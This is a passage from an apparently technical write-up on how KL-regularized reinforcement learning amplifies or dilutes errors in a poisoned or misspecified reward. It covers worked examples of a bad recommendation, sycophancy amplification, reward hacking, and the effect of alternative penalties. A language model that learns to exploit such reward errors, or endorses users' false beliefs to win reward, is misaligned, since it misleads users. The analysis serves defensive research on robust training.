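Suppose the reference model starts with a certain phrase 0.2% of the time and gives the bad recommendation in half of those cases, so that m is 0.001. With β = 0.1 and an error of 2, the optimum starts with the phrase 96% of the time and then almost always gives the bad recommendation. Most of the change is in the choice of opening. *Direct Value Optimization* (2025) defines a soft value for each partly written answer, which lets us calculate this effect one step at a time. An opening becomes more likely if its possible continuations have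 a high soft value.

### Outputs the reference model cannot produce

If the reference model gives every output in A a probability of exactly zero, V_A is minus infinity and the threshold is infinite, so no finite error can make outputs in A appear at the optimum. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) warns that probabilities close to zero can also cause trouble in practice, because the KL penalty can become too large for a computer to handle. It studies control tasks with continuous actions, where a narrow reference policy can make many actions extremely unlikely.

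Language models rarely give exact zeros unless developers restrict sampling, for example to the 40 most likely tokens at each step.

Even then, a model that gives one text zero probability may still produce another text with the same meaning. With this restriction, Cooper and colleagues found 1,289 passages of *The Great Gatsby* that Llama 2 70B could not reproduce exactly but could reproduce almost exactly with a probability of at least 0.001. In one case, a version that differed only in the spacing after a dash had a probability of 0.777.

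A region may have positive mass even if it never appears in samples. According to Wu and colleagues, if 8,192 samples contain no successes, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the probability of success is below about 0.00037. For the bad recommendation at β = 0.1, this bound guarantees only that the threshold is at least 1.79, barely above that of the running example.

Low reference mass can nevertheless prevent training from finding a region that would dominate the optimum. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tested four training methods on a task that the starting model never solved in its samples. None of the methods received a reward, and all had a success rate of zero after training, even though two of them ran for about five times as long as the others. When the starting model succeeded about 20% of the time, all the methods learned to solve the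 task. For the same reason, training would not reinforce an overrated output that it never samples. This protection disappears if training samples the output by chance or if someone adds it to the training data.

### Long random strings

The KL penalty protects strongly against a particular string of random tokens because such a string is so unlikely under the reference model. If the reference model gave all 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary equal probability, any given 50-token string would have a log-probability of −50 × ln(32,000), or about −519. For strings chosen uniformly at random, no model can assign a higher log-probability on average. With a clean reward of −1 and β = 0.1, the threshold error would be about 53. A reward bounded between −1 and 1 cannot produce an error that large, but an unbounded reward model might.

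Length has a similar effect on any error that requires unusual choices throughout the text. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) shows that if a policy systematically departs from the reference model at a fixed fraction of the positions in a piece of reasoning, the KL divergence grows at least in proportion to the length. This growth doesn't occur when training can exploit a reward error by changing only a few tokens. For example, if the reward overrates every answer that starts with five particular random tokens, only those five tokens determine the region's mass. If all tokens are equally likely, the region has a log mass of about −52 and a threshold of about 6.2.

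An ordinary answer can have a very low log-probability because it is long. In their work on probability concentration, Yang and colleagues explain that the log-probability of a long sampled text is close to minus the sum of the model's uncertainty, or entropy, at each token. Wu and colleagues report that a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model averaged 4,125 tokens per answer on MATH500, a mathematics benchmark, with an average entropy of 0.35 per token. A typical answer therefore had a log-probability of roughly −1,400, far lower than that of the 50-token random string.

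Ordinary answers are still common as a group because there are so many of them. An entropy of 1,400 corresponds to about exp(1,400) equally likely answers, whose tiny probabilities add up to nearly one. If the reward overrates only one of these answers, the threshold error at β = 0.1 is at least 140. If it instead overrates a feature that one in a thousand of them share, and all the answers have the same clean reward, the threshold is 0.69.

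## The KL coefficient: when stronger optimization amplifies the poison and when it dilutes it

A smaller KL coefficient, β, makes training optimize the reward more strongly. If the reward is poisoned, this can raise or lower the probability of the poisoned region, A. In the running example with an error of 2, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the probability of the bad recommendation from 0.73% to 96%. With an error of 0.5, the same change lowers it from 0.037% to 0.00067%, even though the odds multiplier exp(δ/β) rises in both cases.

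The two results are compatible because "amplification" can be measured against either the clean policy or the reference model. A positive error always makes A more likely than it is under the clean policy, and a smaller β always increases the odds multiplier. But the poisoned policy makes A more likely than it is under the reference model only if the corrupted reward favours A over the alternatives. With the smaller error, the poisoned policy gives the bad recommendation more often than the clean policy but less often than the reference model.

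### The sign rule

Suppose the clean reward is constant within A and constant within B, and let the gap be the amount by which the clean reward of B exceeds that of A. The clean odds of A are then m/(1 − m) · exp(−gap/β). Multiplying them by exp(δ/β) and taking logarithms gives the poisoned mass:

ln(p'/(1 − p')) = ln(m/(1 − m)) + (δ − gap)/β.

A smaller β therefore raises p' if δ exceeds the gap and lowers it if δ is below the gap. In the running example the gap is 1:

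| β | Poisoned mass, δ = 0.5 | Poisoned mass, δ = 1 | Poisoned mass, δ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.091% | 0.1% | 0.12% |
| 1 | 0.061% | 0.1% | 0.27% |
| 0.5 | 0.037% | 0.1% | 0.73% |
| 0.2 | 0.0082% | 0.1% | 13% |
| 0.1 | 0.00067% | 0.1% | 96% |

In the middle column, the error exactly cancels the gap, so all outputs have the same reward and β has no effect. In the last column, the probability of the bad recommendation passes one half at β ≈ 0.145, where the threshold error equals 2.

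*Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyzes a simplified model of training with noisy rewards, in which the KL penalty pulls the log odds of bad outputs back towards their reference value at a speed equal to β times their distance from it. If the reward pushes the log odds at a constant speed of δ − gap, the two effects balance at the value in the formula, so the reward determines the direction of the change and a larger β makes the change smaller.

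A developer who doesn't know the error size can't tell whether to raise or lower β. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 nearly eliminates the bad recommendation if the error is 2, but makes that recommendation 55 times as common if the error is 0.5. The two risks are unequal, however, because p' stays below the reference mass at every β when the error is smaller than the gap, but can get close to one as β falls when the error is larger. If the reference mass is tolerable, a larger β is therefore safer for limiting A, although it also gives up some of the improvement from the clean part of the reward.

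### Rewards that vary within a region

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study when training makes a model more likely to endorse a user's false belief. Their result covers any rewards and any set of outputs. In this notation, with M_A and M_B as the reference model's averages of exp(r/β) in each region under the corrupted reward,

p' − m = m · (1 − m) · (M_A − M_B) / Z.

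The poisoned mass therefore exceeds the reference mass exactly when M_A is larger than M_B. When β is large, the exponential is nearly linear, so comparing the two regions' mean rewards is enough to tell which is larger. At smaller β, the highest-reward outputs in each region carry more weight, which can reverse the direction of the change.

Shapira and colleagues give an example in which every sycophantic answer has a reward of 1, while the other answers usually have a reward of 0 but occasionally a much higher one. If 1% of the others have a reward of 2 and the reference model is sycophantic half the time, the sycophantic share rises to 83% as β falls to about 0.44, returns to 50% at about 0.22, and drops to 0.45% at 0.1.

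As 1/β increases, the log odds of A over B change at a rate equal to the average corrupted reward of the optimal policy's outputs in A minus the average in B, so the turning point comes where the two averages are equal. In the example, the non-sycophantic answers have an average reward of 0.02 under the reference model. Lowering β to about 0.44 raises this average to 1, the same as for the sycophantic answers, and lowering β further favours the non-sycophantic ones. Developers whose model is near the optimum can estimate both averages from samples and so predict the effect of a slightly smaller β.

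Real reward models favour agreement with a false belief on some prompts and correction on others. Shapira and colleagues generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of many prompts containing a false belief, then scored them with public reward models. Agreement had the higher mean reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. They then drew several answers from a language model and kept the one with the highest reward. Drawing more answers increased sycophancy on the prompts where agreement had the higher mean and reduced it on the others. Drawing more answers favours high rewards more strongly, as lowering the KL coefficient does, although selecting the best of several answers is not the same as training with a KL penalty.

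Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that keeps training from raising agreement above its reference level. The penalty is β · ln(M_A/M_B) when this is positive, which equals δ − gap if rewards are constant within each region. In the running example with an error of 2, the penalty is 1, half the error. It returns the bad recommendation to its reference probability of 0.1%, but at β = 0.1 that is still 22,000 times its probability under the clean policy.

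### How varied good answers can outcompete a fixed bonus

When rewards have a normal distribution, the effect of their spread has an exact formula. If the rewards in a region have mean μ and standard deviation σ under the reference model, the average of exp(r/β) is exp(μ/β + σ²/(2β²)). The log odds of A are then

ln(p'/(1 − p')) = ln(m/(1 − m)) + (δ − gap)/β + (σ_A² − σ_B²)/(2β²),

where the gap is now the difference between the mean clean rewards. As β falls, the last term grows faster than the one before it, so the region with the more varied rewards eventually wins, even if its mean is lower.

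Suppose ordinary answers in the running example still have a mean reward of 0 but now have a standard deviation of 0.5, while every bad recommendation has the same reward. With an error of 2, the poisoned mass is:

| β | Ordinary answers all score 0 | Ordinary answers vary, σ_B = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.24% |
| 0.5 | 0.73% | 0.45% |
| 0.25 | 5.2% | 0.73% |
| 0.125 | 75% | 0.10% |
| 0.1 | 96% | 0.0082% |

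When answers vary in reward, the probability of the bad recommendation stays at or below 0.73% at any β. At β = 0.1, this variation divides the odds of the bad recommendation by exp(12.5), or about 270,000. Poisoning the reward still multiplies those odds by exp(20), because the variation lowers them by the same factor with or without the poison.

This dilution depends on very rare answers. At β = 0.1, the tilt raises the average reward of ordinary answers from 0 to σ_B²/β = 2.5, which is five standard deviations above the original mean. Only about one in 3.5 million of the reference model's ordinary answers scores that high. The bad recommendation has a frequency of one in 1,000, so it is about 3,500 times as common as those answers.

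Training may never sample such answers. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero on 16 sampled answers per question for 1.6 passes through the data, or about 26 answers per question on average. In 26 draws from the reference model, the chance of seeing the bad recommendation is about 2.6%, while the chance of seeing an ordinary answer with a reward of at least 2.5 is below one in 100,000. Over many similar prompts, training would probably sample the bad recommendation long before it sampled the answers that could outcompete it.

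If training never finds an ordinary answer with a reward above 1 (two standard deviations), the best policy over the remaining outputs gives the bad recommendation 5.7% of the time at β = 0.1, about 700 times the rate in the table. If the limit is one standard deviation, the rate is 72%. However, training doesn't sample only from the reference model. As good answers become more common, training can find even better ones, so the first samples don't necessarily determine the outcome.

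The way training uses samples adds to the difficulty. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes a common method, used there without a KL penalty, that compares each attempt's reward with its group's average. If every attempt in a group receives the same reward, the group provides no signal. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analyses an algorithm that instead adds a bonus to the estimated rewards of rarely tried actions, then samples from the tilt towards these raised estimates, so it explores those actions more. This suits a short list of actions, but a language model has far too many possible outputs to try each one.

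Very high rewards may also be rarer in practice than under a normal distribution with the same variance, which would weaken the dilution. The Starling rewards that Kwa and colleagues measured, for example, were approximately normal but skewed left. And if rewards have a maximum, all the probability moves to the region containing the highest-scoring output as β approaches zero, regardless of the variances.

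Variation in the error within A increases the poisoned mass. If the error is normally distributed across bad recommendations with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5, the two variances cancel and the poisoned mass at β = 0.1 returns to 96%.

### The effective coefficient

A value of β means little without the scale of the reward, because the tilt depends only on r/β. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) writes the objective with a separate reward scale a and penalty weight λ, then divides by a, which leaves one effective coefficient, λ/a. Multiplying every reward by ten at β = 0.1 therefore has the same effect on the optimum as lowering β to 0.01.

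Some algorithms rescale rewards automatically. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used for R1, samples a group of answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose one answer in a group of 16 has a reward of 1 and the others have 0. The standard deviation is 0.242, so the difference between that answer's reward and the others' grows from 1 to 4.13. Within this group, the effective KL coefficient is about a quarter of the stated one.

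The rescaled difference would still be 4.13 if the original difference were only 0.01. When the other answers tie, dividing by the standard deviation preserves the direction of a reward difference but not its size, so an error barely larger than the gap changes the update as much as an enormous one. Some newer recipes subtract the mean without dividing, which preserves the scale of the reward. Examples include those in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) and *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a report on a model for science and mathematics questions.

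Replacing the reference model during training also lowers the effective coefficient. DeepSeek replaced R1-Zero's reference model every 400 steps in a run of 10,400 steps, which makes 26 periods. If training reached the optimum in every period under a fixed reward, the changes in log odds would add up to the same result as a single period with β/26, or about 0.00004 instead of the stated 0.001. Stopping before the optimum has the effect of a larger β.

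### Summing or averaging the penalty over tokens

The KL divergence in the formula compares whole outputs. The probability of an output is the product of its token probabilities, so its log ratio is the sum of the log ratios at each token, and the divergence is the expected sum of the divergences at each token. *Beyond the Last Loop* (2026) uses this fact to show that an objective with a KL penalty at every token has the usual exponential tilt as its unique optimum. If a policy's divergence from the reference model is 0.01 at each of 1,000 tokens, the total is 10, and at β = 0.1 the penalty subtracts 1 from the reward.

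Some implementations average over the tokens instead. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), which describes a model for catalytic materials, divides the summed log ratio by the number of tokens, T. In the example, the divergence becomes 0.01 and the penalty 0.001. If all outputs have the same length and the reward still applies to the whole output, averaging is equivalent to dividing β by T. For answers of 100 tokens, a stated β of 0.1 acts like 0.001, and an error of 2 multiplies the odds by exp(2,000). The sign rule still applies, so an error smaller than the gap would make the bad recommendation even rarer than before.

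If outputs differ in length, an averaged penalty no longer gives a simple tilt. Maximizing the reward minus this penalty gives

ln(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) = T(y) · (r(x, y) − c)/β − 1,

where T(y) is the length of the output and c is a constant for the prompt that makes the probabilities sum to one. For the same reward above c, an output ten times as long has roughly ten times the exponent. An overrated long answer can therefore gain far more than an equally overrated short one.

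The reward term also needs checking. The objectives in *DeepSeek-V3.2* and *SmartThinker* (2026), a method for shortening chains of reasoning, divide both the reward term and the KL term by a number of tokens. When all answers have the same length, this rescales the whole objective without changing the balance between reward and penalty. So the same stated β can imply a coefficient hundreds of times smaller in one program than in another.

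A KL penalty can also fail to constrain the model because of where the code applies it. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) examines the simplest estimate of KL divergence, the log ratio of the probabilities that the trained and reference models give the sampled tokens. Subtracting this estimate from the reward gives the correct gradient on average when training uses fresh samples. If it is added to the training loss instead, its gradient averages zero, so a run with β set to 1 optimizes the same objective as a run with no penalty, but with more noise. Several of the paper's runs with the estimate in the loss became unstable.

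### Coefficients in recent practice

KL coefficients in recent reports vary widely, and many are very small. *DeepSeek-R1* uses 0.001. *Through the Valley* (2025), on training small models to reason at length, uses 0.0001. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) uses 0.001 for a language model on school mathematics problems, and 0.04 in smaller experiments that penalize drift from a recent copy of the policy. *ReviewGuard* (2026), a system for assisting peer review, uses 0.1, which is high by comparison.

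Other recipes set β to zero. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, calls removing the KL term common practice. *DeepTool* (2026), which trains models to use tools while reasoning, also lists a coefficient of 0. The reason is sometimes to save resources. *Aryabhata 2* could not fit a reference model into the memory of its two GPUs, and *SmartThinker* mentions the extra computation needed for the reference probabilities.

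Performance is another reason. *AGPO* (2026), which introduces a variant of GRPO, compares three coefficients on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. Accuracy on the MATH benchmark was 77.2% at β = 0, 76.8% at 0.0005 and 76.3% at 0.001. However, performance at β = 0 declined noticeably when training continued for hundreds of steps. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that the best penalty strength varies by subject and that a weak penalty, or none, can work better for mathematics.

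Dymetman points out that without the penalty, the objective does not depend on the original model. This is the extreme case of the sign rule. If rewards are constant within each region, an optimal policy always gives the bad recommendation when the error exceeds the gap and never gives it when the error is smaller.

Weak KL penalties have also caused problems in other experiments. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) describes a reward model that tended to collapse on some benchmark subsets, including chat and harmlessness, when the coefficient was too small. *Where to Look* (2026) trained a model to move through a scene to a target viewpoint. The model's overall success rate fell from 24.8% before reinforcement learning to 15.0% after training with β = 0.05 and 9.4% with β = 0.01. In *Target Policy Optimization*, GRPO's error rose during training when the penalty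 was removed and rewards were sparse. None of these experiments isolates the effect of a known reward error, so the failures may come from unstable training rather than from successful optimization of a bad reward.

To calculate the odds multiplier for a real run, we need to know the reward scale. Shah and colleagues gave correct mathematical answers a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, and did not divide by the standard deviation. For the runs that subtracted the KL estimate from the reward, an error of 1 would have these effects at the optimum:

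| β | Odds multiplier for an error of 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 |
| 0.3 | 28 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 |
| 0.05 | 485 million |

Accuracy was higher at smaller β, so developers who tune the coefficient for performance will tend to choose values that make the multiplier very large. *Through the Valley* also uses rewards of 0 and 1, with a coefficient of 0.0001, so an error of 1 would give a multiplier of exp(10,000) before GRPO's rescaling. The rescaling at least doubles the exponent, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is at most 0.5.

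Wrongly accepted answers can remain rare despite these enormous multipliers, because with rewards of 0 and 1 they earn no more than correct answers. As β approaches zero, the two kinds of answer take all the probability and split it in the same ratio as in the reference model. If the reference model gives wrongly accepted answers 0.1% of the time and correct ones 20% of the time, the poisoned mass approaches 0.5%. On a harder question, where the reference model still gives wrongly accepted answers 0.1% of the time but correct ones only 0.01%, the poisoned mass approaches 91%.

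A learned reward model has no such built-in ceiling. In the second reinforcement learning stage for R1, DeepSeek used preference-based rewards from learned models only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because it had found that training on them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

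## What happens to the factor when KL is replaced by another penalty

The odds multiplier exp(δ/β) is exponential because the KL penalty depends on the logarithm of π/π_ref. Other penalties give different functions, some of which grow much more slowly. In the running example with an error of 2 and β = 0.1, the bad recommendation makes up 96% of answers under KL but only 1.1% under a chi-squared penalty. Part of this gap arises because β values are not comparable across penalties.

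### The general formula

Let w = π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) be the factor by which training changes an output's probability. KL belongs to a family of penalties called f-divergences, which have the form

β · E_ref[f(w)],

where E_ref is the average over the reference model's outputs and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. For KL, f(w) = w · ln w. The argument for KL carries over, with the slope of f, written f′, in place of the logarithm: at the optimum, r − β · f′(w) equals the same constant c for every output that keeps some probability. Solving for w gives

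w = (f′)⁻¹((r − c)/β),

where (f′)⁻¹ is the inverse of the slope function and c makes the probabilities sum to one. The slope for KL is ln w + 1, and its inverse is an exponential.

*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) proves that this optimum is unique for any strictly convex f, provided the reference model gives every output a positive probability. If the slope of f stays finite as w approaches zero, low-reward outputs can get a probability of exactly zero. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that an earlier version of the formula, in *Beyond Reverse KL* (2023), excludes such penalties, so every output keeps a positive weight under that version.

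### The chi-squared penalty

The chi-squared penalty is β · ½ · E_ref[(w − 1)²]. Its slope function is w − 1, so the optimum is

w = 1 + (r − c)/β,

or zero where this is negative. The weight grows linearly in r/β. If no weight is negative, averaging both sides over the reference model's outputs shows that c is the reference model's average reward.

In the running example the average corrupted reward is 0.001. The weight of the poisoned region, A, is 1 + 0.999/0.1 = 10.99, and the weight of everything else, B, is 1 − 0.001/0.1 = 0.99. Multiplying each weight by its reference probability gives 0.01099 and 0.98901, which sum to one.

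A reward error now adds probability instead of multiplying the odds. It raises rewards in A by δ and the average reward by mδ, so as long as no weight reaches zero, the probability of A rises by

m · (1 − m) · δ/β,

whatever the clean rewards are. For A to reach half of all answers, its corrupted reward must exceed the others by about β/(2m), or 50 in the running example. The threshold error is therefore about 51, compared with 1.69 under KL. If the reference mass falls tenfold, β/(2m) rises tenfold, whereas the KL threshold rises by only 0.23.

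The odds multiplier can be infinite. Under the clean reward, the formula gives A a weight of about −9, so the clean policy never makes the bad recommendation. The error raises the probability of that recommendation from exactly zero to 1.1%.

*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that changing the penalty is equivalent to keeping KL and transforming the reward. For the chi-squared penalty as defined here, the transformed reward is β · ln(1 + (r − c)/β). This shrinks the gap between A and B from 1 to 0.24, close to the 0.23 that the sigmoid gave earlier. Some papers omit the ½ from the penalty, so their β must be half as large to give the same optimum.

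### Mixed and reversed penalties

Huang and colleagues add the chi-squared and KL penalties together with equal weight. Up to a constant, the optimum then satisfies

w + ln w = (r − c)/β.

For large w the first term dominates, so w grows roughly linearly with the reward. For small w the logarithm dominates, so probabilities fall exponentially as the reward falls but never reach zero. In the running example the weights are 8.81 for A and 0.992 for B. The left-hand side is 10.99 for A and 0.98 for B, and the difference of 10 matches the reward gap, which is 1, divided by β. The poisoned mass is 0.001 × 8.81, or 0.88%.

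Reversing the arguments of KL gives the penalty β · KL(π_ref, π), which many papers call "forward KL". At the optimum, the factor is w = β/(c − r), where c is a constant larger than every reward. In the running example, c is about 1.000111, which gives A a probability of 0.90 and B a probability of 0.10.

| Penalty, β = 0.1 | Clean mass | Poisoned mass, δ = 2 | Threshold error |
|---|---|---|---|
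| KL | 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 96% | 1.69 |
| Reversed KL | 9.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 90% | 1.20 |
| Chi-squared | 0 | 1.1% | 51.0 |
| Chi-squared plus KL | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.88% | 51.6 |

Reversed KL gives almost no protection against a poisoned reward on outputs that the reference model rarely produces. If the reference model made the bad recommendation once in a trillion answers instead of once in a thousand, the poisoned mass would still be 90%. The penalty averages over the reference model's own outputs, so it grows when training takes probability away from common answers but hardly depends on where that probability goes. It even allows outputs that the reference model cannot produce.

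### The Rényi penalty

In their work on heavy-tailed rewards, Zhang and colleagues study the Rényi divergence, defined for α > 1 as

D_α = ln(E_ref[w^α])/(α − 1).

It approaches KL as α approaches one, and D₂ equals ln(1 + E_ref[(w − 1)²]). They consider the policy with the highest average reward among those whose divergence is within a fixed limit. Unless the limit is loose enough to allow only top-scoring outputs, the optimal weight is proportional to

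(r − t)^(1/(α − 1)) for rewards above a threshold t, and zero otherwise.

This factor is a truncated power law. Suppose one output's reward exceeds t by 1 and another's by 9. Training then favours the second output by a factor of 81 when α = 1.5, 9 when α = 2 and 3 when α = 3. The factor is linear when α = 2, as it is for the chi-squared optimum.

In the running example, a limit of 0.1 on KL divergence allows the bad recommendation in up to 3.7% of answers, while the same limit on D₂ caps it at 1.1%. The result is very different when the divergence is penalized with a fixed coefficient instead of limited. A policy that always makes the bad recommendation, in the reference model's proportions, has w = 1,000 for every output it produces. Its Rényi divergence is therefore ln(1,000), or 6.91, for every α, the same as its KL divergence. At β = 0.1 this policy scores 1 − 0.69 = 0.31, the highest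 possible score when α = 2, so the optimal policy's poisoned mass is 100%. The score also has a local maximum at a poisoned mass near 0.6%, where gradual training might stop.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a policy's Rényi divergence limits how much its average reward can rise if large rewards become rare quickly enough under the reference model. Their condition still allows some heavy-tailed rewards, for which KL gives no such limit. The chi-squared penalty also constrains the earlier policy that produced rewards above 1,000 once in 100 outputs. That policy's KL divergence was only 0.15, but its chi-squared penalty, ½ · E_ref[(w − 1)²], is about 50,000.

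They also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on the exaggerated rewards described earlier, using Rényi penalties with α from 2 to 10. The stronger reward model's score usually rose and then levelled off, instead of collapsing as it did under KL. However, β was 1 in every run, and the Rényi divergence of a given policy never falls as α rises, so raising α made the penalty stricter as well as changing its shape.

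### Comparing penalties at equal improvement

A stricter penalty might only make the model learn less from every reward, in which case raising β under KL would work just as well. To check this, we can choose β separately for each penalty so that the model improves by the same amount on a clean task, then use those values of β in the running example. In the clean task, as in the earlier arithmetic question, the reference model is right 10% of the time, and the reward is 1 higher for correct answers than for wrong ones.

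| Correct answers after training on the clean task | Poisoned mass, KL | Reversed KL | Chi-squared | Chi-squared plus KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.89% | 38% | 0.54% | 0.59% |
| 90% | 7.5% | 89% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| 99% | 47% | 99% | 1.1% | 1.5% |

Reaching 90% on the clean task requires a β of 0.228 under KL and 0.1125 under chi-squared. The KL tilt then multiplies the odds by 81 in both tasks, which raises the probability of the bad recommendation from 0.1% to 7.5%. Under chi-squared, that probability rises to 0.001 + 0.000999/0.1125, or 0.99%. The chi-squared penalty's advantage is therefore about sevenfold here instead of nearly ninetyfold, and it is less than twofold if the clean task needs only a modest improvement.

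This advantage depends on the good answers being 100 times as common as the bad recommendation. If the reference model gave correct answers only once in a thousand tries, every penalty would affect them and the bad recommendation equally, and training that raised one to 90% would also raise the other to 90%. Chi-squared limits errors on rare outputs by weakening the effect of any reward on a rare output, including correct rewards, so it would do worse than KL if good answers were rarer than the poisoned ones.

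### What Huang and colleagues prove about over-optimization

Huang and colleagues study over-optimization, in which further training raises the learned reward but lowers true quality. Their data are n comparisons between answers drawn from the reference model, with labels that follow the Bradley–Terry rule. Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO by replacing ln w with w + ln w, the slope of the mixed penalty. The constant c cancels when two answers are compared, just as Z does in DPO. *Beyond Reverse KL* had already extended DPO to several other penalties.

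For any comparison policy, they prove that with high probability χPO falls short of its true reward by at most a constant times

V · exp(2R) · √(C · ln(N/ε)/n).

Here C is the average of π/π_ref over the comparison policy's outputs, R is the largest possible reward, V bounds the differences between implicit rewards, N is the number of candidate policies, and ε is the probability that the bound fails. C is small for a policy that mostly gives answers the reference model often produces. The result requires that the candidate policies include the optimal policy for the true reward and that β suit the comparison policy. The factor exp(2R) can be large, about 22,000 at R = 5.

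An example shows why KL lacks this guarantee. Suppose the reward is fitted to n comparisons, and the reference model gives a safe answer, worth 0.5, half the time. Two rare answers each have probability 1/(2n), one worth 1 and the other worth 0. All remaining answers are worth 0. For large n, there is about a 13% chance that neither rare answer appears in the comparisons. The fitted reward may then swap their values, because the data contain no information about which one is good.

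Suppose that happens with n = 1,000 and β = 1/√n, or 0.032. The KL optimum gives the worthless rare answer 99.99% of the time, while the chi-squared optimum gives it 0.9% of the time. Chi-squared falls 0.004 short of the 0.5 reward for always giving the safe answer, while KL falls about 0.03 short even at its best β, near 0.145. Huang and colleagues add a second prompt and prove that KL's loss can shrink no faster than 1/ln n at any β, whereas χPO's shrinks like 1/√n. The proof assumes that ties between the two reward functions are resolved in favor of the wrong one.

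The theorem concerns honest labels that are too few, not poisoned ones. But one step of the proof holds for any error e:

E_π|e| ≤ √(E_ref[w²] · E_ref[e²]).

In the running example, E_ref[e²] is 0.001 × 2² = 0.004. For the chi-squared policy, E_ref[w²] is 1.10, so the average error of its outputs is at most 0.066, and the actual average is 0.022. For the KL policy, E_ref[w²] is about 915, which gives a limit of 1.91, almost equal to the actual average error.

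Huang and colleagues tested χPO on summarizing Reddit posts, starting from a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The large gaps occur at settings that suit DPO poorly. With each method at its best setting, the two differ by 0.7 percentage points, which is within the standard errors. Huang and colleagues also tuned two extra parameters of χPO that DPO does not have. The experiment therefore supports the claim that χPO tolerates a poor choice of β or too much training, but not the claim that it gives better summaries when developers tune both methods well.

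### A bound based on correlation

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a bound for rewards that may be wrong by any amount on some outputs. They assume only that the training reward and the true reward have a positive correlation ρ over the reference model's outputs. If G is a policy's gain in true reward over the reference model and G′ is its gain in training reward, each divided by that reward's standard deviation under the reference model, then

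G ≥ (1/ρ) · (G′ − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)),

where χ² = E_ref[(w − 1)²], without the ½. To prove it, write the standardized training reward as ρ times the standardized true reward plus a remainder with variance 1 − ρ². The square root is the most that the policy can gain from the remainder.

The bound does not apply to the simplest version of the running example, because the two rewards rank A and B in opposite orders, giving a correlation of −1. If ordinary answers vary in quality with a standard deviation of 0.5, the correlation is 0.992, even though the training reward overrates every bad recommendation by 2. For a policy that always makes the bad recommendation, G′ is about 2.0 and the square root is about 4.0, so the bound allows a loss of 2.0 standard deviations. The actual loss is almost exactly that.

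The bound suggests subtracting √χ² from the reward, with a coefficient equal to √(1 − ρ²) times the training reward's standard deviation. The bound guarantees an improvement only when its right-hand side is positive. Calculating ρ requires the true reward.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the chi-squared penalty in a language model experiment that used a small reward model for training and a larger one as the true reward. With the best coefficient for each penalty, the median true reward over five runs was 16.94 for chi-squared and 16.81 for KL. The starting model scored 16.37, and training without a penalty reduced the score to 9.16. This comparison is fairer than one that fixes β, but the difference of 0.13 is smaller than the standard deviation of the KL runs, 0.27.

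They also compared penalties in four control tasks, applying them to the distribution of situations that a policy reaches as well as to its actions. Chi-squared scored clearly higher than KL in a small grid world, 9.17 to 7.07, but KL had the best result in a pandemic simulation, −10.24 to −10.68. For a language model that gives a single answer, a penalty on situations is the same as a penalty on actions.

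### Optimal against a worst-case reward

Some work describes penalized policies as robust to wrong rewards. In *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021) prove that the optimal policy under a convex penalty is also optimal, without any penalty, for a certain worst-case reward. An imaginary adversary chooses this reward to make the best achievable score low, but is penalized for departing from the training reward.

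Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, describe the set of changes available to the adversary. If Δ is the amount by which the adversary lowers each output's reward, the condition for KL is

E_ref[exp(Δ/β)] ≤ 1.

For every reward in this set, the policy's average reward is at least its original penalized score. The worst case subtracts Δ = β · ln w from the original reward. As in the derivation of the tilt, this leaves every output with the same reward, so every policy, including this one, is optimal.

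The poison in the running example is far outside this set. The clean reward is 2 below the training reward in A and equal to it in B, so E_ref[exp(Δ/β)] is 0.001 × exp(20) + 0.999, or about 485,000. The guarantee is an average reward of at least 0.31 for rewards inside the set, but the poisoned policy's average clean reward is −0.96. Within the set, the adversary can lower A's reward by at most β · ln(1/m), which is 0.69 here, and only by raising the reward of other outputs.

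The penalties also give different lower bounds on the policy's average clean reward. Each bound is the penalized score minus a term for the adversary's change to the reward, Δ. For KL, this term is β · (E_ref[exp(Δ/β)] − 1), or about 48,500 for this poison, so the bound is not useful. For chi-squared, the term is 0.1 × 0.001 × (20 + 20²/2) = 0.022 and the penalized score is 0.006, so the average clean reward is at least −0.016. The actual value is −0.011.

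Even an error inside the KL set can greatly change the policy. The adversary may lower A's reward by 0.5 if it raises B's by 0.016. If those altered rewards were the clean ones, the training reward would contain an error of 0.516 in favour of A. At β = 0.1, that error multiplies the odds of A by about 174.

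## Why errors on rare outputs are missed in testing, and how to look for them

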